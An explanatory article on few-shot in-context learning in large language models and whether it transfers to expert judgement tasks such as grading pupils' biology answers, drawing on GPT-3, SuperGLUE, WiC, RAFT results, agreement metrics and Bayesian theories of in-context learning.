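# Few-shot learning in large language models and its transfer to specialised judgement tasks

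## What few-shot learning is and what would count as transfer

Few-shot learning means getting a large language model to do a task by putting a few worked examples in its input, without retraining it. The practice became widely known through OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of that model on more than two dozen language datasets. Most fluent readers could check the answers to many of the tasks, such as translating a sentence or answering a question about a passage. But specialists set the standard for grading a biology answer or assessing medical advice, and that standard may not appear anywhere in the text the model learned from. The question of transfer is whether few-shot learning also works for such judgements when nobody has tuned the prompt or trained the model for the job.

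### Models, weights and prompts

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It calculates these probabilities using adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. In pre-training, a training program goes through an enormous body of text, compares the model's predictions with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) report the general view that a model that repeats this process enough times acquires knowledge of language and the world that it can then apply to other tasks.

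A prompt is the text given to a model. Xiao and Zhu write the probability of an output y given a prompt x as Pr(y | x). The model's weights don't change between requests, so users have to put anything they want to tell the model about a task in x. The model's verdict is also generated text, so a model asked for "pass" or "fail" may write a sentence about the answer's merits, and someone then has to extract the label. One way to avoid this is to compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels and choose the most likely one.

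Brown and colleagues classify prompts by how many demonstrations they contain. A demonstration is a worked input-and-answer pair that shows the model the task. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds a single demonstration, and a few-shot prompt typically has 10 to 100. The upper figure came from GPT-3's context window, the most text it could take in at once, which was 2,048 tokens. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) gives 128,000 tokens for some later models and uses "many-shot" for prompts with hundreds or even thousands of demonstrations. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that a prompt of that size can hold nearly as many examples as an entire training dataset. All of this is in-context learning, which means that the prompt changes what the model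 does without changing its weights, so the effect of the demonstrations disappears when they are removed.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of a task. Brown and colleagues say this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that the model also follows new instructions. This matters when comparing older results with newer ones, because Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without any fine-tuning, whereas today's chat assistants have been trained extensively to follow instructions before anyone gives them a "zero-shot" prompt.

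### One task set up three ways

A question from Israeli school biology shows the differences. Pupils are told that cigarette smoke contains carbon monoxide (CO), which binds more strongly than oxygen to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They then have to explain how high CO levels impair exercise. A full answer links four steps: CO occupies the haemoglobin, less oxygen reaches the cells, cellular respiration slows, and the muscles have less energy.

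As a bare instruction, the prompt might be this:

> A teacher asked pupils to explain how carbon monoxide makes exercise harder for smokers. Read the answer below. Write "pass" if it explains the effect and "fail" if it does not.
>
> *CO sits on the red blood cells, so oxygen can't get to the muscles.*

The answer has the right idea but stops before it gets to energy. Some teachers would pass it and others would not, and the words "explains the effect" are too vague to decide between them. The model has to rely on whatever notion of a good explanation its weights contain.

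A few-shot prompt keeps the instruction and puts four demonstrations before the new answer. The pupils' answers here are invented, but modelled on real ones translated from Hebrew in *Anna Karenina Strikes Again* (Gurin Schleifer, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues, 2024).

| Pupil's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| CO takes oxygen's place on haemoglobin, so cells get less oxygen. They need it for respiration, so they release less energy and the muscles tire sooner. | pass |
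| Smoking is bad for your lungs and makes you cough. | fail |
| Haemoglobin picks up CO, and then less oxygen gets to the muscles. | fail |
| With CO on the haemoglobin, blood brings less oxygen. Respiration slows, the cells make less ATP (their energy supply), and muscles can't keep contracting. | pass |
| CO sits on the red blood cells, so oxygen can't get to the muscles. | *(for the model to fill in)* |

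Most of the new information is in the third row. The answer there is true but incomplete, and its label suggests that a pupil must explain more than the muscles to pass. After seeing that row, a careful human reader would fail the new answer too.

For a classifier, the same labelled answers become training data. The four rows would go into a file with several hundred others and no instruction, and a training program would adjust the weights until the model's labels matched the teacher's. The finished classifier takes an answer and returns a label, without needing demonstrations.

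Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, set up few-shot and trained versions of this task and of a related question about anaemia. They scored each answer on a rubric of ten yes-or-no criteria rather than as a single pass or fail. One criterion is whether the pupil mentions a change in the rate or amount of energy production. Each criterion has its own prompt for each question, which makes 20 prompts. A prompt casts the model as an expert in biology assessment, names the criterion, tells it to ignore the rest of the answer when scoring, and supplies two to ten demonstrations, half of them positive. For the trained version, the researchers fine-tuned a Hebrew language model on the answers of 669 pupils, with a separate classifier for every prompt. With ten demonstrations for each of ten criteria, even the few-shot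 version can require a hundred expert labels per question.

### Two meanings of "prompt tuning"

In everyday use, tuning a prompt means choosing its wording. A teacher might write ten versions of the instruction, run each one on 200 answers she has already graded, and keep the version whose grades match hers most often. This is called prompt selection. The 200 answers are held-out examples, which are labelled cases kept out of the prompt and used to choose or test a method. When software rewrites the prompt, guided by labelled examples or other feedback, the procedure is called prompt optimisation.

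A language model first converts each token of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) uses "prompt tuning" to mean putting extra vectors in front of the text and training them on labelled examples while the model's own weights stay fixed. The trained vectors, called a soft prompt, need not correspond to any words, so a teacher could not read them to find out what standard they encode.

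For the question of transfer, "prompt tuning" covers both choosing a prompt's wording and training prompt vectors, because both use up experts' labels. A model that grades well "without prompt tuning" must do so with neither.

### What a demonstration can add

In a judgement task, the output is a verdict, label or score on a given piece of work or text. A language model that does such a task is an LLM judge. For example, any competent speaker can judge whether a film review is favourable, because common usage fixes what "favourable" means. In a specialised judgement task, the standard comes from trained experts or a particular institution. The carbon monoxide question combines a widely shared standard with a specialised one. Whether an answer is biologically true is textbook knowledge, which probably appeared many times in a large model's training data. Moriah Ariely, who wrote the question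 and the rubric, decided how much of the causal chain a pupil must spell out.

Demonstrations may supply only an output format, such as one word, "pass" or "fail", with no commentary. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes the demonstrations in most of its test tasks as only formatting guides. Demonstrations may also indicate which familiar task the user has in mind, so that the model grades the answer instead of correcting its spelling or writing a better one. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition. By their definition, it depends on the inputs and the labels, but not on which label goes with which input. If the verdicts in the table above were shuffled, it would still be obvious that the task was grading.

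When the model does not already hold a standard, it has to learn it from how the answers and verdicts are paired, so swapping the verdicts on the third and fourth answers would teach it the wrong standard. Pan and colleagues call the ability to pick up a new pairing of inputs and labels task learning, and they test for it by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". Learning what these symbols stand for is less demanding than learning a standard, because the model could already tell positive from negative, but it may never have drawn the line between a sufficient and an insufficient explanation where an examiner draws it. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots that sort objects, between examples that select a routine the robot already has and examples that have to establish a new rule, such as which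 size of object goes in which slot. Brown and colleagues deliberately defined their terms to leave open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognised patterns from its training.

A few demonstrations are also rarely enough to identify a standard. In the table, both passing answers are much longer than both failing ones, so a model that passed long answers and failed short ones would get all four right. It would also fail the new answer, but for a reason that has nothing to do with biology. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) therefore separates predicting the label from recovering the rule behind it, and uses sets of demonstrations that only one rule can fit, although a set of real pupils' answers may fit several.

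### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters grade the same 100 answers. They agree on 80, passing 70 and failing 10. On the other 20 they disagree, with each rater passing ten that the other fails.

| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **First rater fails** | 10 | 10 |

If the first rater is an expert and the second is a model, the model's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the expert's, which here is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. A model that passed every answer without reading it would do just as well, because the expert passed 80 of them.

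F1 is calculated for one label at a time. For "fail", precision is the proportion of the model's "fail" verdicts that the expert agrees with, and recall is the proportion of the expert's "fail" verdicts that the model finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here both are 10 out of 20, so F1 for "fail" is 0.50. For "pass" it is 0.875. A study's reported F1 can therefore depend heavily on the label it chooses, and the model that passes everybody gets an even higher F1 for "pass", about 0.89. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the labels with equal weight. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) use it in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* because it is better suited to uneven classes. Macro-F1 is 0.69 for the model in the table and 0.44 for the one that passes everybody.

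Cohen's kappa deals with the problem directly, by removing the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater passes 80% of the answers and fails 20%. If they assigned verdicts at random at those rates, they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the answers and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so expected agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which means the raters achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. The model that passes every answer gets a kappa of zero.

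The same rate of agreement can give quite different kappas depending on the mix of good and bad answers, so kappas from different sets of answers are hard to compare. If both raters had passed half the answers and still agreed on 80, expected agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. For numerical scores, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

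### The criterion for transfer

Few-shot learning has transferred to a specialised judgement task if the model agrees with experts on new cases nearly as well as the experts agree with each other. This only counts if the prompt was not chosen for how well its outputs matched those experts' labels.

The model has to be compared with a second expert because a kappa is only good or bad relative to how well experts agree. A model that reaches 0.60 is doing badly if two experts reach 0.90, but about as well as could be expected if they reach 0.62. On the biology questions, Ariely and a second rater independently scored 130 answers, and their kappas ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 across the criteria. That agreement is hard to match, and the second rater had some training, since the two had first scored about 5% of the 669 answers (about 33) together. The comparison still seems fair, because a school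 would presumably train a new examiner in much the same way. More caution is needed where experts barely agree among themselves, because a model can match them without having learned much of a standard.

New cases appear neither in the prompt nor in the model's training data. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues tested on 152 other pupils, whose answers came from a separate round of data collection after a two-year gap. Public benchmarks carry a greater risk that the model has already seen the cases. Brown and colleagues found that some of their test material might have been in the web text GPT-3 trained on, and they marked or withheld the affected results.

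The condition on the prompt follows an argument in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021). A teacher who grades 200 answers to choose between ten prompts, then puts four more graded answers in the winning prompt, has used 204 labelled answers, not four. Her method should be compared with a classifier trained on all 204. Perez and colleagues call her method tuned few-shot learning, and reserve the term true few-shot learning for cases where the prompt and all the settings are chosen using only the few given examples. The demonstrations themselves may carry the experts' labels, because they need labels to show the model how to judge.

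Even careful studies can use test labels to choose a setting. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues took their prompts from earlier work and drew the demonstrations at random, which is close to the ideal. But they first ran OpenAI's GPT-4o with two, four, six, eight and ten demonstrations, saw that ten did best on the test answers, and then ran two more expensive models on those same answers with ten only. This is still tuned few-shot learning by Perez and colleagues' definition, although picking one of five settings makes only light use of the labels and ten would have been a natural guess anyway.

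## Benchmark results from GPT-3 and from real labelling work

GPT-3's 2020 benchmark results involve little expert judgement, but they are still relevant to transfer. They indicate how much a few demonstrations can improve performance, and they revealed a weakness in comparing texts that is directly relevant to grading. A year later, the RAFT benchmark tested transfer to specialised judgement more directly by using labelling tasks that people needed done.

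### What demonstrations added as models grew

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of text. GPT-3 usually refers to the largest. They drew the demonstrations for each test question at random. When a task offered a choice of answers, they compared the probabilities the model gave each one.

Demonstrations can improve a model's score a great deal without teaching it anything about the subject. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up, it got 64.3% right with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a full few-shot prompt. T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter Google model fine-tuned for question answering, scored 50.1% under the same restriction. The demonstrations were questions about other things, so they could hardly have supplied the missing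 facts, but they could show what sort of answer was wanted, such as a bare name instead of a sentence. The gain was much larger on another quiz dataset, WebQuestions, where GPT-3 rose from 14.4% with no demonstrations to 41.5% with a few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected that the dataset's questions or its style of answer were unlike what GPT-3 had seen in training.

Across 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size and few-shot scores rose faster. Brown and colleagues wrote that the widening gap "perhaps" suggests larger models are better at learning from context. The reasoning is that a larger model's greater knowledge should raise both scores alike, so if the few-shot score rises more, the model must also be getting more out of the demonstrations.

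The clearest case was LAMBADA, in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage. Demonstrations written as fill-in-the-blank exercises lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%. With only one demonstration, even the largest model did worse (72.5%) than with none, possibly because a pattern is hard to spot in a single example.

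This is good evidence that large models make better use of a prompt. It is weaker evidence that they can learn a new standard from one, because the LAMBADA demonstrations showed only the answer format, which was exactly one word. The study came closest to teaching new content in a small test with invented words. Given a prompt saying that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote a sensible sentence about an excited little sister doing "crazy farduddles". But that prompt stated the definition, whereas a pupil's graded answers give only indirect evidence of the examiner's standard.

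### The tasks that compare two texts

SuperGLUE is a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with 32 demonstrations per task and compared it with BERT-Large, a far smaller Google model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, and with the best fine-tuned system of the time. For tasks that SuperGLUE scores in two ways, the table gives the mean.

| Task | What the model must do | GPT-3, few-shot | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned system |
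|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a name missing from a statement about a news story | 90.7 | 71.7 | 92.9 |
| WSC | Work out whom or what a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| RTE | Say whether one text implies another | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
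| CB | Say whether a text implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither | 63.8 | 79.7 | 95.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark every correct answer to a question about a passage | 53.0 | 47.1 | 75.3 |
| WiC | Say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| **Average** | | **71.8** | **69.0** | **89.0** |

GPT-3's average score was slightly higher than BERT-Large's, but its results varied widely by task. It nearly matched the best system on COPA but scored 49.4% on WiC (Word-in-Context), where random guessing would score 50%. The researchers tried several phrasings of the WiC question, and none worked well.

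COPA suits a language model because the likelier effect of an event is usually also the likelier continuation of a text about it. This does not help with WiC. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 tended to do badly at comparing two sentences or snippets, whether to judge if a word has the same meaning in both, if one paraphrases the other, or if one implies the other. The figures in the table fit this pattern. GPT-3 averages about 61 across WiC, RTE and CB, compared with about 74 for BERT-Large, but it leads by 78 to 66 on the other five tasks.

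Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On ANLI, a set of inference questions chosen to be hard for language models, the seven smaller GPT-3 models scored at about chance (33%), even with demonstrations. The largest model scored almost halfway between chance and the best fine-tuned system in the last of the test's three rounds.

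This weakness matters for judgement because much grading involves comparing two texts. To apply the energy criterion from the carbon monoxide rubric, a grader has to decide whether the pupil's sentence implies a change in energy production. This is an inference question, with the pupil's answer as one text and the criterion as the other. Someone checking medical advice against a guideline faces the same kind of question. A reader in 2020 who saw only the average of 71.8 could not have known that GPT-3 was weak at this kind of comparison.

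For six of the eight tasks, Brown and colleagues drew a new random set of 32 demonstrations for every test question. The test as a whole therefore used many more than 32 labelled examples, and the score averages over better and worse sets. A teacher who has graded only 32 answers has a single set, which may do better or worse than that average.

### WiC after GPT-3

Brown and colleagues thought the design of GPT-3 might explain the trouble. It processes text from left to right, so it processes the first sentence without access to the second. BERT is bidirectional, so it processes each word using the words on both sides. They suggested building a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size.

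The architectural explanation for GPT-3's failure on WiC turned out to be wrong, or at least unnecessary, because the failure went away with size and training. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared later models on WiC with one demonstration each. DeepMind's Chinchilla was still at chance, but Google's PaLM, which reads from left to right as GPT-3 does, rose well above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

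A model can score above chance on WiC and still often disagree with the human labels. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) examines why the task remains difficult even for models that clearly know what words mean. It tests six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. WiC doesn't specify how fine a distinction should count as a difference in meaning. In one of the paper's examples, "club" refers to a social or sporting club in one sentence and an administrative body in the other. The human label is "same meaning" because both are organised groups, but a model that distinguishes between the two kinds of group answers "different".

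So the researchers added a list of the word's possible senses to the prompt. On pairs that turn on fine distinctions, average accuracy rose from 67.7% to 71.9%. On pairs with broader distinctions it rose from 74.9% to 81.0%, and to 84.9% when the models also explained themselves before answering. Part of the gain may come from the extra information about the word, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. But the same models picked the right broad sense for a word in a single sentence 92.7% of the time when they explained themselves first, so ignorance of the words cannot be the whole trouble. With newer models it is even less likely to be. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 match systems built specially for choosing word senses, and models can explain a word's meaning in context with up to 98% accuracy, according to *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*

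The models also tended to see different meanings where the annotators saw the same one. On the broad distinctions, they recognised at least 93% of the pairs with different meanings, but only 56% to 74% of the pairs with the same meaning, depending on the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues had people review 140 of the supposed errors on fine distinctions, the reviewers judged the model right in 76. That count may be too high, because a single reviewer handled most of the cases and gave the verdict after reading the model's explanation. Even so, a good share of the disagreement seems to be about how finely to distinguish meanings.

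The biology question has the same difficulty when the prompt is only an instruction, and a list of senses helps with WiC roughly as a rubric helps with grading. But GPT-3 must have failed on WiC in 2020 for a different reason. WiC is designed to have equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, so a model that consistently distinguished senses slightly too finely would still have scored well above 50%.

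### RAFT and its fifty labels

Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) designed *RAFT* to measure few-shot learning on work that people would otherwise give to research assistants. Several of them worked at Ought, which built the research tool Elicit. They collected eleven labelling tasks that had arisen in practice and supplied 50 labelled examples for each, because in their experience Elicit's users were willing to label about that many. They picked the examples at random, as someone starting a new task would more or less have to, and provided no separate validation set for choosing a prompt. Each task came with written instructions like those for human labellers.

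The scores below are macro-F1. The last column is for a program that gives every case the most common label.

| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-3, few-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence from a medical report concern an adverse drug effect? | .830 | .686 | .163 | .446 |
| Which of 77 types of query is a bank customer making? | .607 | .299 | .000 | .000 |
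| Does a paper's impact statement mention a harmful application? | .857 | .679 | .572 | .353 |
| For which of three levels of English learner is an article written? | .646 | .431 | .323 | .164 |
| Does a legal sentence overrule an earlier decision? | .917 | .937 | .378 | .337 |
| Is an institution a university, a company or a research institute? | .908 | .769 | .628 | .271 |
| Does a paper belong in a review of research on charitable giving? | .468 | .516 | .027 | .493 |
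| Is a paper about the safety of transformative AI? | .609 | .656 | .362 | .344 |
| Is a clause in a company's terms of service potentially unfair? | .627 | .574 | .164 | .471 |
| Is a tweet hate speech against women or immigrants? | .722 | .526 | .303 | .366 |
| Does a tweet contain a complaint? | .897 | .821 | .290 | .391 |
| **Average** | **.735** | **.627** | **.292** | **.331** |

With no demonstrations, GPT-3 did worse on average than the program that never reads the text, probably in part because it gave nearly every case the rarer label on two tasks. In the charitable-giving task, the score for always choosing the most common label implies that about 97% of the papers do not belong in the review. A labeller who marked every paper "included" would score 0.027, which is GPT-3's zero-shot score. The same calculation for adverse drug effects gives 0.163, which also matches GPT-3's score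 exactly. On these two tasks, the demonstrations probably improved GPT-3's results at first by stopping it from overusing the rarer label, which has little to do with expertise.

Alex and colleagues also recast the tasks as language inference, in which a model judges whether a tweet implies a statement such as "this is a complaint". This helped only a little. BART, a smaller model trained on inference data, averaged 0.382 without demonstrations.

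Each few-shot prompt contained the task's instructions, some demonstrations and the new case, all of which had to fit into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. After subtracting the instructions and separators, the researchers reserved a quarter of the remaining space for the new case and divided the rest equally among the demonstrations, cutting off whatever didn't fit. If the instructions and separators take 248 tokens, for example, the new case gets 450 of the remaining 1,800. Five demonstrations then get 270 tokens each, but 25 get only 54 each, which is enough for a tweet but far too little for a newspaper article. This may partly explain why GPT-3 did poorly on the impact statements and the graded articles. Context windows are now large enough that the limit no longer applies to most labelling work.

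For each new case, a search program picked the most similar labelled examples. The researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the first token of each permitted label and chose the label with the highest, rather than having GPT-3 write out an answer.

They settled the details by leave-one-out cross-validation, hiding one of the 50 labelled examples, predicting its label with the help of the others, and repeating this for all 50. Task-specific instructions beat a generic list of labels by 0.593 to 0.551 on average, and similar examples beat random ones by 0.622 to 0.593. The number of demonstrations varied by task. All these choices relied on the labels supplied with the benchmark, so the result comes close to what Perez and colleagues call true few-shot learning.

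Fifty examples are too few to choose settings reliably. For the terms-of-service task, five demonstrations scored 0.789 in cross-validation, while 10, 25 and 49 scored between 0.548 and 0.643. The procedure chose five because it scored highest, but that score was probably due largely to luck, and GPT-3 scored 0.574 on the real test.

### Matching crowd workers on expert tasks

Alex and colleagues recruited their human labellers on a crowdsourcing platform. The workers had the same instructions and 50 examples as GPT-3 and could search the web. For most tasks, they first had to pass a qualifying round. Five workers labelled each case, and the most common answer was used. The workers beat GPT-3 on eight of the eleven tasks.

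GPT-3's lead over the crowd workers on the charitable-giving papers, one of the three exceptions, means very little. GPT-3 scored 0.516 and the workers 0.468, but giving every paper the label "not included" scores 0.493. The workers labelled 200 of these papers, of which only five or six would have belonged in the review at the rate implied by that baseline, so a couple of different decisions could have reversed the order.

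The researchers classed four tasks as needing expertise: adverse drug effects, overruling, unfair terms of service, and AI safety papers. Crowd workers clearly beat GPT-3 on only the first, by 0.830 to 0.686. They led by 0.053 on terms of service, while GPT-3 led by 0.020 on overruling and 0.047 on AI safety papers. The workers' scores are based on 100 cases per task, so the three smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

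GPT-3's results on three of the four tasks don't show expert-level performance, because the crowd workers it was compared with weren't experts. On two of those tasks, terms of service and AI safety papers, GPT-3 and the workers both scored only around 0.6, so the tie mostly shows that the fifty examples and the instructions failed to convey the standard to either. The AI safety labels depend on whether the challenge of making transformative AI go well had motivated a paper, which the instructions describe as "inherently subjective".

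The Overruling score was higher, at 0.937, but AdaBoost, a much simpler program that used only counts of words and short phrases, reached 0.838 after training on the same 50 sentences. Judges who overrule a decision tend to say so in recognisable language, so a task that lawyers ordinarily do may still be solvable mostly from its vocabulary. Benchmark labels in general call for the same caution. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks including RAFT, classifies the question-answering test TruthfulQA under "knowledge", although TruthfulQA's makers described it as a test of whether a model's answers are truthful.

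The adverse-drug task is a better example of a specialised standard. One of its examples, "No regional side effects were noted", is labelled "not ADE-related" (ADE means adverse drug effect). The sentence is about side effects in the everyday sense, but it reports that none occurred. Crowd workers seem to have picked up conventions like this from the instructions and examples better than GPT-3 did.

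In the terms-of-service task, the instructions contain most of the standard. Under them, for example, a clause that binds customers to the terms simply because they use the service always counts as potentially unfair. A careful reader could apply that rule without a law degree. In cross-validation, the full instructions raised GPT-3's score on this task from 0.438 to 0.691, the largest gain on any of the eleven tasks. This is consistent with the idea that written rules can partly replace expertise, although the task's cross-validation scores predicted its test score poorly.

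RAFT does not show whether any of these scores is close to expert agreement, because no second lawyer or pharmacologist labelled the same test cases. Alex and colleagues said a stronger human baseline was needed and invited others to collect one. T-Few, which fine-tunes a model on the 50 examples, later scored above the crowd workers' average, but this is also a comparison with non-experts.

Researchers were still using RAFT in 2026, though not always to measure the best models' accuracy. *CAOS* (2026) tests a method that expresses uncertainty by returning a set of labels meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time. With Llama2-7B, a small model that was already old, and predictions based on single demonstrations, the method met this target on seven of nine RAFT tasks. Neither this result nor GPT-3's score of 0.627 is a good guide to how often a current model would choose the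 right label.

### Leaked test data and prompts fitted to the test

Brown and colleagues tried to remove their test material from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. To estimate the effect on scores, they removed from each benchmark every test example that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, then compared the score on the remaining examples with the original score.

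In a quarter of the benchmarks, the filter flagged more than half of the examples, yet most scores hardly changed when those examples were left out. Many of the matches were harmless. In three reading-comprehension datasets, the filter flagged over 90% of the examples, but in every case the researchers checked by hand, the training text contained the passage but not the questions and answers. The overlap was more serious for the Winograd pronoun puzzles. The training data contained 132 of the 273 puzzles, although leaving out the flagged ones lowered the score by only 2.6%.

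The method cannot reliably separate memorisation from differences in question difficulty. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy was three points lower on the clean questions, which could mean that the model had memorised answers to the flagged questions or that those questions were easier. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, which suggests that the flagged questions may have been easier. Memorisation could also go undetected if the clean questions were easier, though Brown and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have happened often.

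The risk that a model was trained on the test data has grown for older benchmarks with every new crawl of the web. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues built new sentence pairs instead of using the original WiC. RAFT's organisers keep the test labels off their own site, but Alex and colleagues note that the labels for nine of the eleven datasets are publicly available elsewhere. Anyone testing a 2026 model on those nine would have to show that the labels were not in its training data.

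Labels can also affect a score when the people writing the prompts use them. When a separate development set was available (labelled data for trying things out), Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of demonstrations on it and used the best one for the test. This is ordinary practice, and the final score is fair as long as the test data is separate. For many benchmarks, however, the test labels were private and GPT-3 was too large to run on the test server, so the published scores come from the development data.

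With a few-shot prompt, GPT-3 scored about 55% on the WiC development set, which could be read as an early sign of ability. Wei and colleagues point out that this advantage did not hold on the test server, where GPT-3 scored 49.4%.

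## Theory and experiments on what the demonstrations contribute

Demonstrations more than doubled GPT-3's average score on RAFT, but they could have done so either by teaching the model a new standard or only by helping it recognise a task it could already do. Researchers have tried to distinguish between these explanations with theories of in-context learning and experiments that alter the demonstrations.

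### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

One theory treats in-context learning as inference about which task the user has in mind. Pre-training leaves the model with many possible tasks, each with a starting probability, or prior. The demonstrations make some tasks more probable and others less, and the model's answer averages over all of them:

p(answer | input, demonstrations) = sum over tasks of p(answer | input, task) × p(task | demonstrations)

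The first factor is the probability of the answer if that task were the right one. The second is the probability of the task given the demonstrations. It comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each task's prior by the probability of the demonstrations under that task, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the model considers only two standards for the carbon monoxide question. Under the lenient standard, an answer passes if it says less oxygen reaches the muscles. Under the strict one, it must also link this to energy. The model initially gives the lenient standard a probability of 0.9 and the strict one 0.1. The teacher grades strictly, and each of her demonstrations is three times as likely under the strict standard, so the odds of strict to lenient start at 1 to 9 and triple with each demonstration. The last column assumes that the new answer would fail with probability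 0.95 under the strict standard and 0.20 under the lenient one.

| Demonstrations | Odds, strict to lenient | Probability of the strict standard | Probability of "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Two demonstrations are enough to change the likelier verdict from "pass" to "fail". But few real demonstrations would change the odds between the two standards by a factor of three. An answer that says only that smoking makes you cough fails under both standards, so it doesn't change the odds. The useful demonstrations are true but incomplete answers, because the two standards disagree on them. If only one in four of the teacher's answers is like that, she needs about sixteen demonstrations to get the effect of four useful ones.

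A small number of informative demonstrations can overcome a low prior. If the strict standard started at a probability of one in a million, thirteen would take it past 0.5. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a similar theoretical result, in which the bound on the model's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate tasks and shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

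A standard the model lacks has a prior probability of zero, and no number of demonstrations can raise that probability, because three times zero is still zero. The probability instead goes to whichever available standard fits the demonstrations best, so the model could become very confident in the wrong one.

### A proof and a synthetic language

The survey credits this theory to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They attribute in-context learning to the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that infers that a text is a biography can predict the next word better. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the model can use the same kind of inference to predict "Polish".

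A few-shot prompt, however, is very improbable text by the standards of the training data, because no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still settle on the right task as demonstrations accumulate, if the evidence inside each demonstration outweighs the error from these unnatural joins. After n demonstrations, the weight of a rival task relative to the right one contains the factor exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. In the grading example r is −ln 3, or about −1.1, so each demonstration cuts the lenient standard's relative weight to a third. Longer demonstrations help in the proof because the wording of the input, like the label, is evidence about the task.

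The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's task is in that distribution. To see what happens without those assumptions, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five hidden "concepts", each with its own rules for which symbol follows which, and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. This is the closest experimental match to the zero-prior case. If large models behaved the same way, few-shot prompting could fail on specialised judgement tasks that their training data didn't cover.

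These artificial results may not carry over to real language models. The artificial model was trained on only five concepts, which gave it little to build on, whereas a real model has seen many marking schemes and arguments about what counts as an explanation. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts by recombining parts it has learned separately. An examiner's standard could well be such a combination, since "mentions energy" and "links each cause to its effect" are both familiar requirements. The artificial results also depended on the type of network. With 64 demonstrations, a 16-layer transformer reached 84.7% accuracy, while an LSTM, an older design, reached 95.8% with about a quarter of the parameters, perhaps because its structure resembles the process that generated the text.

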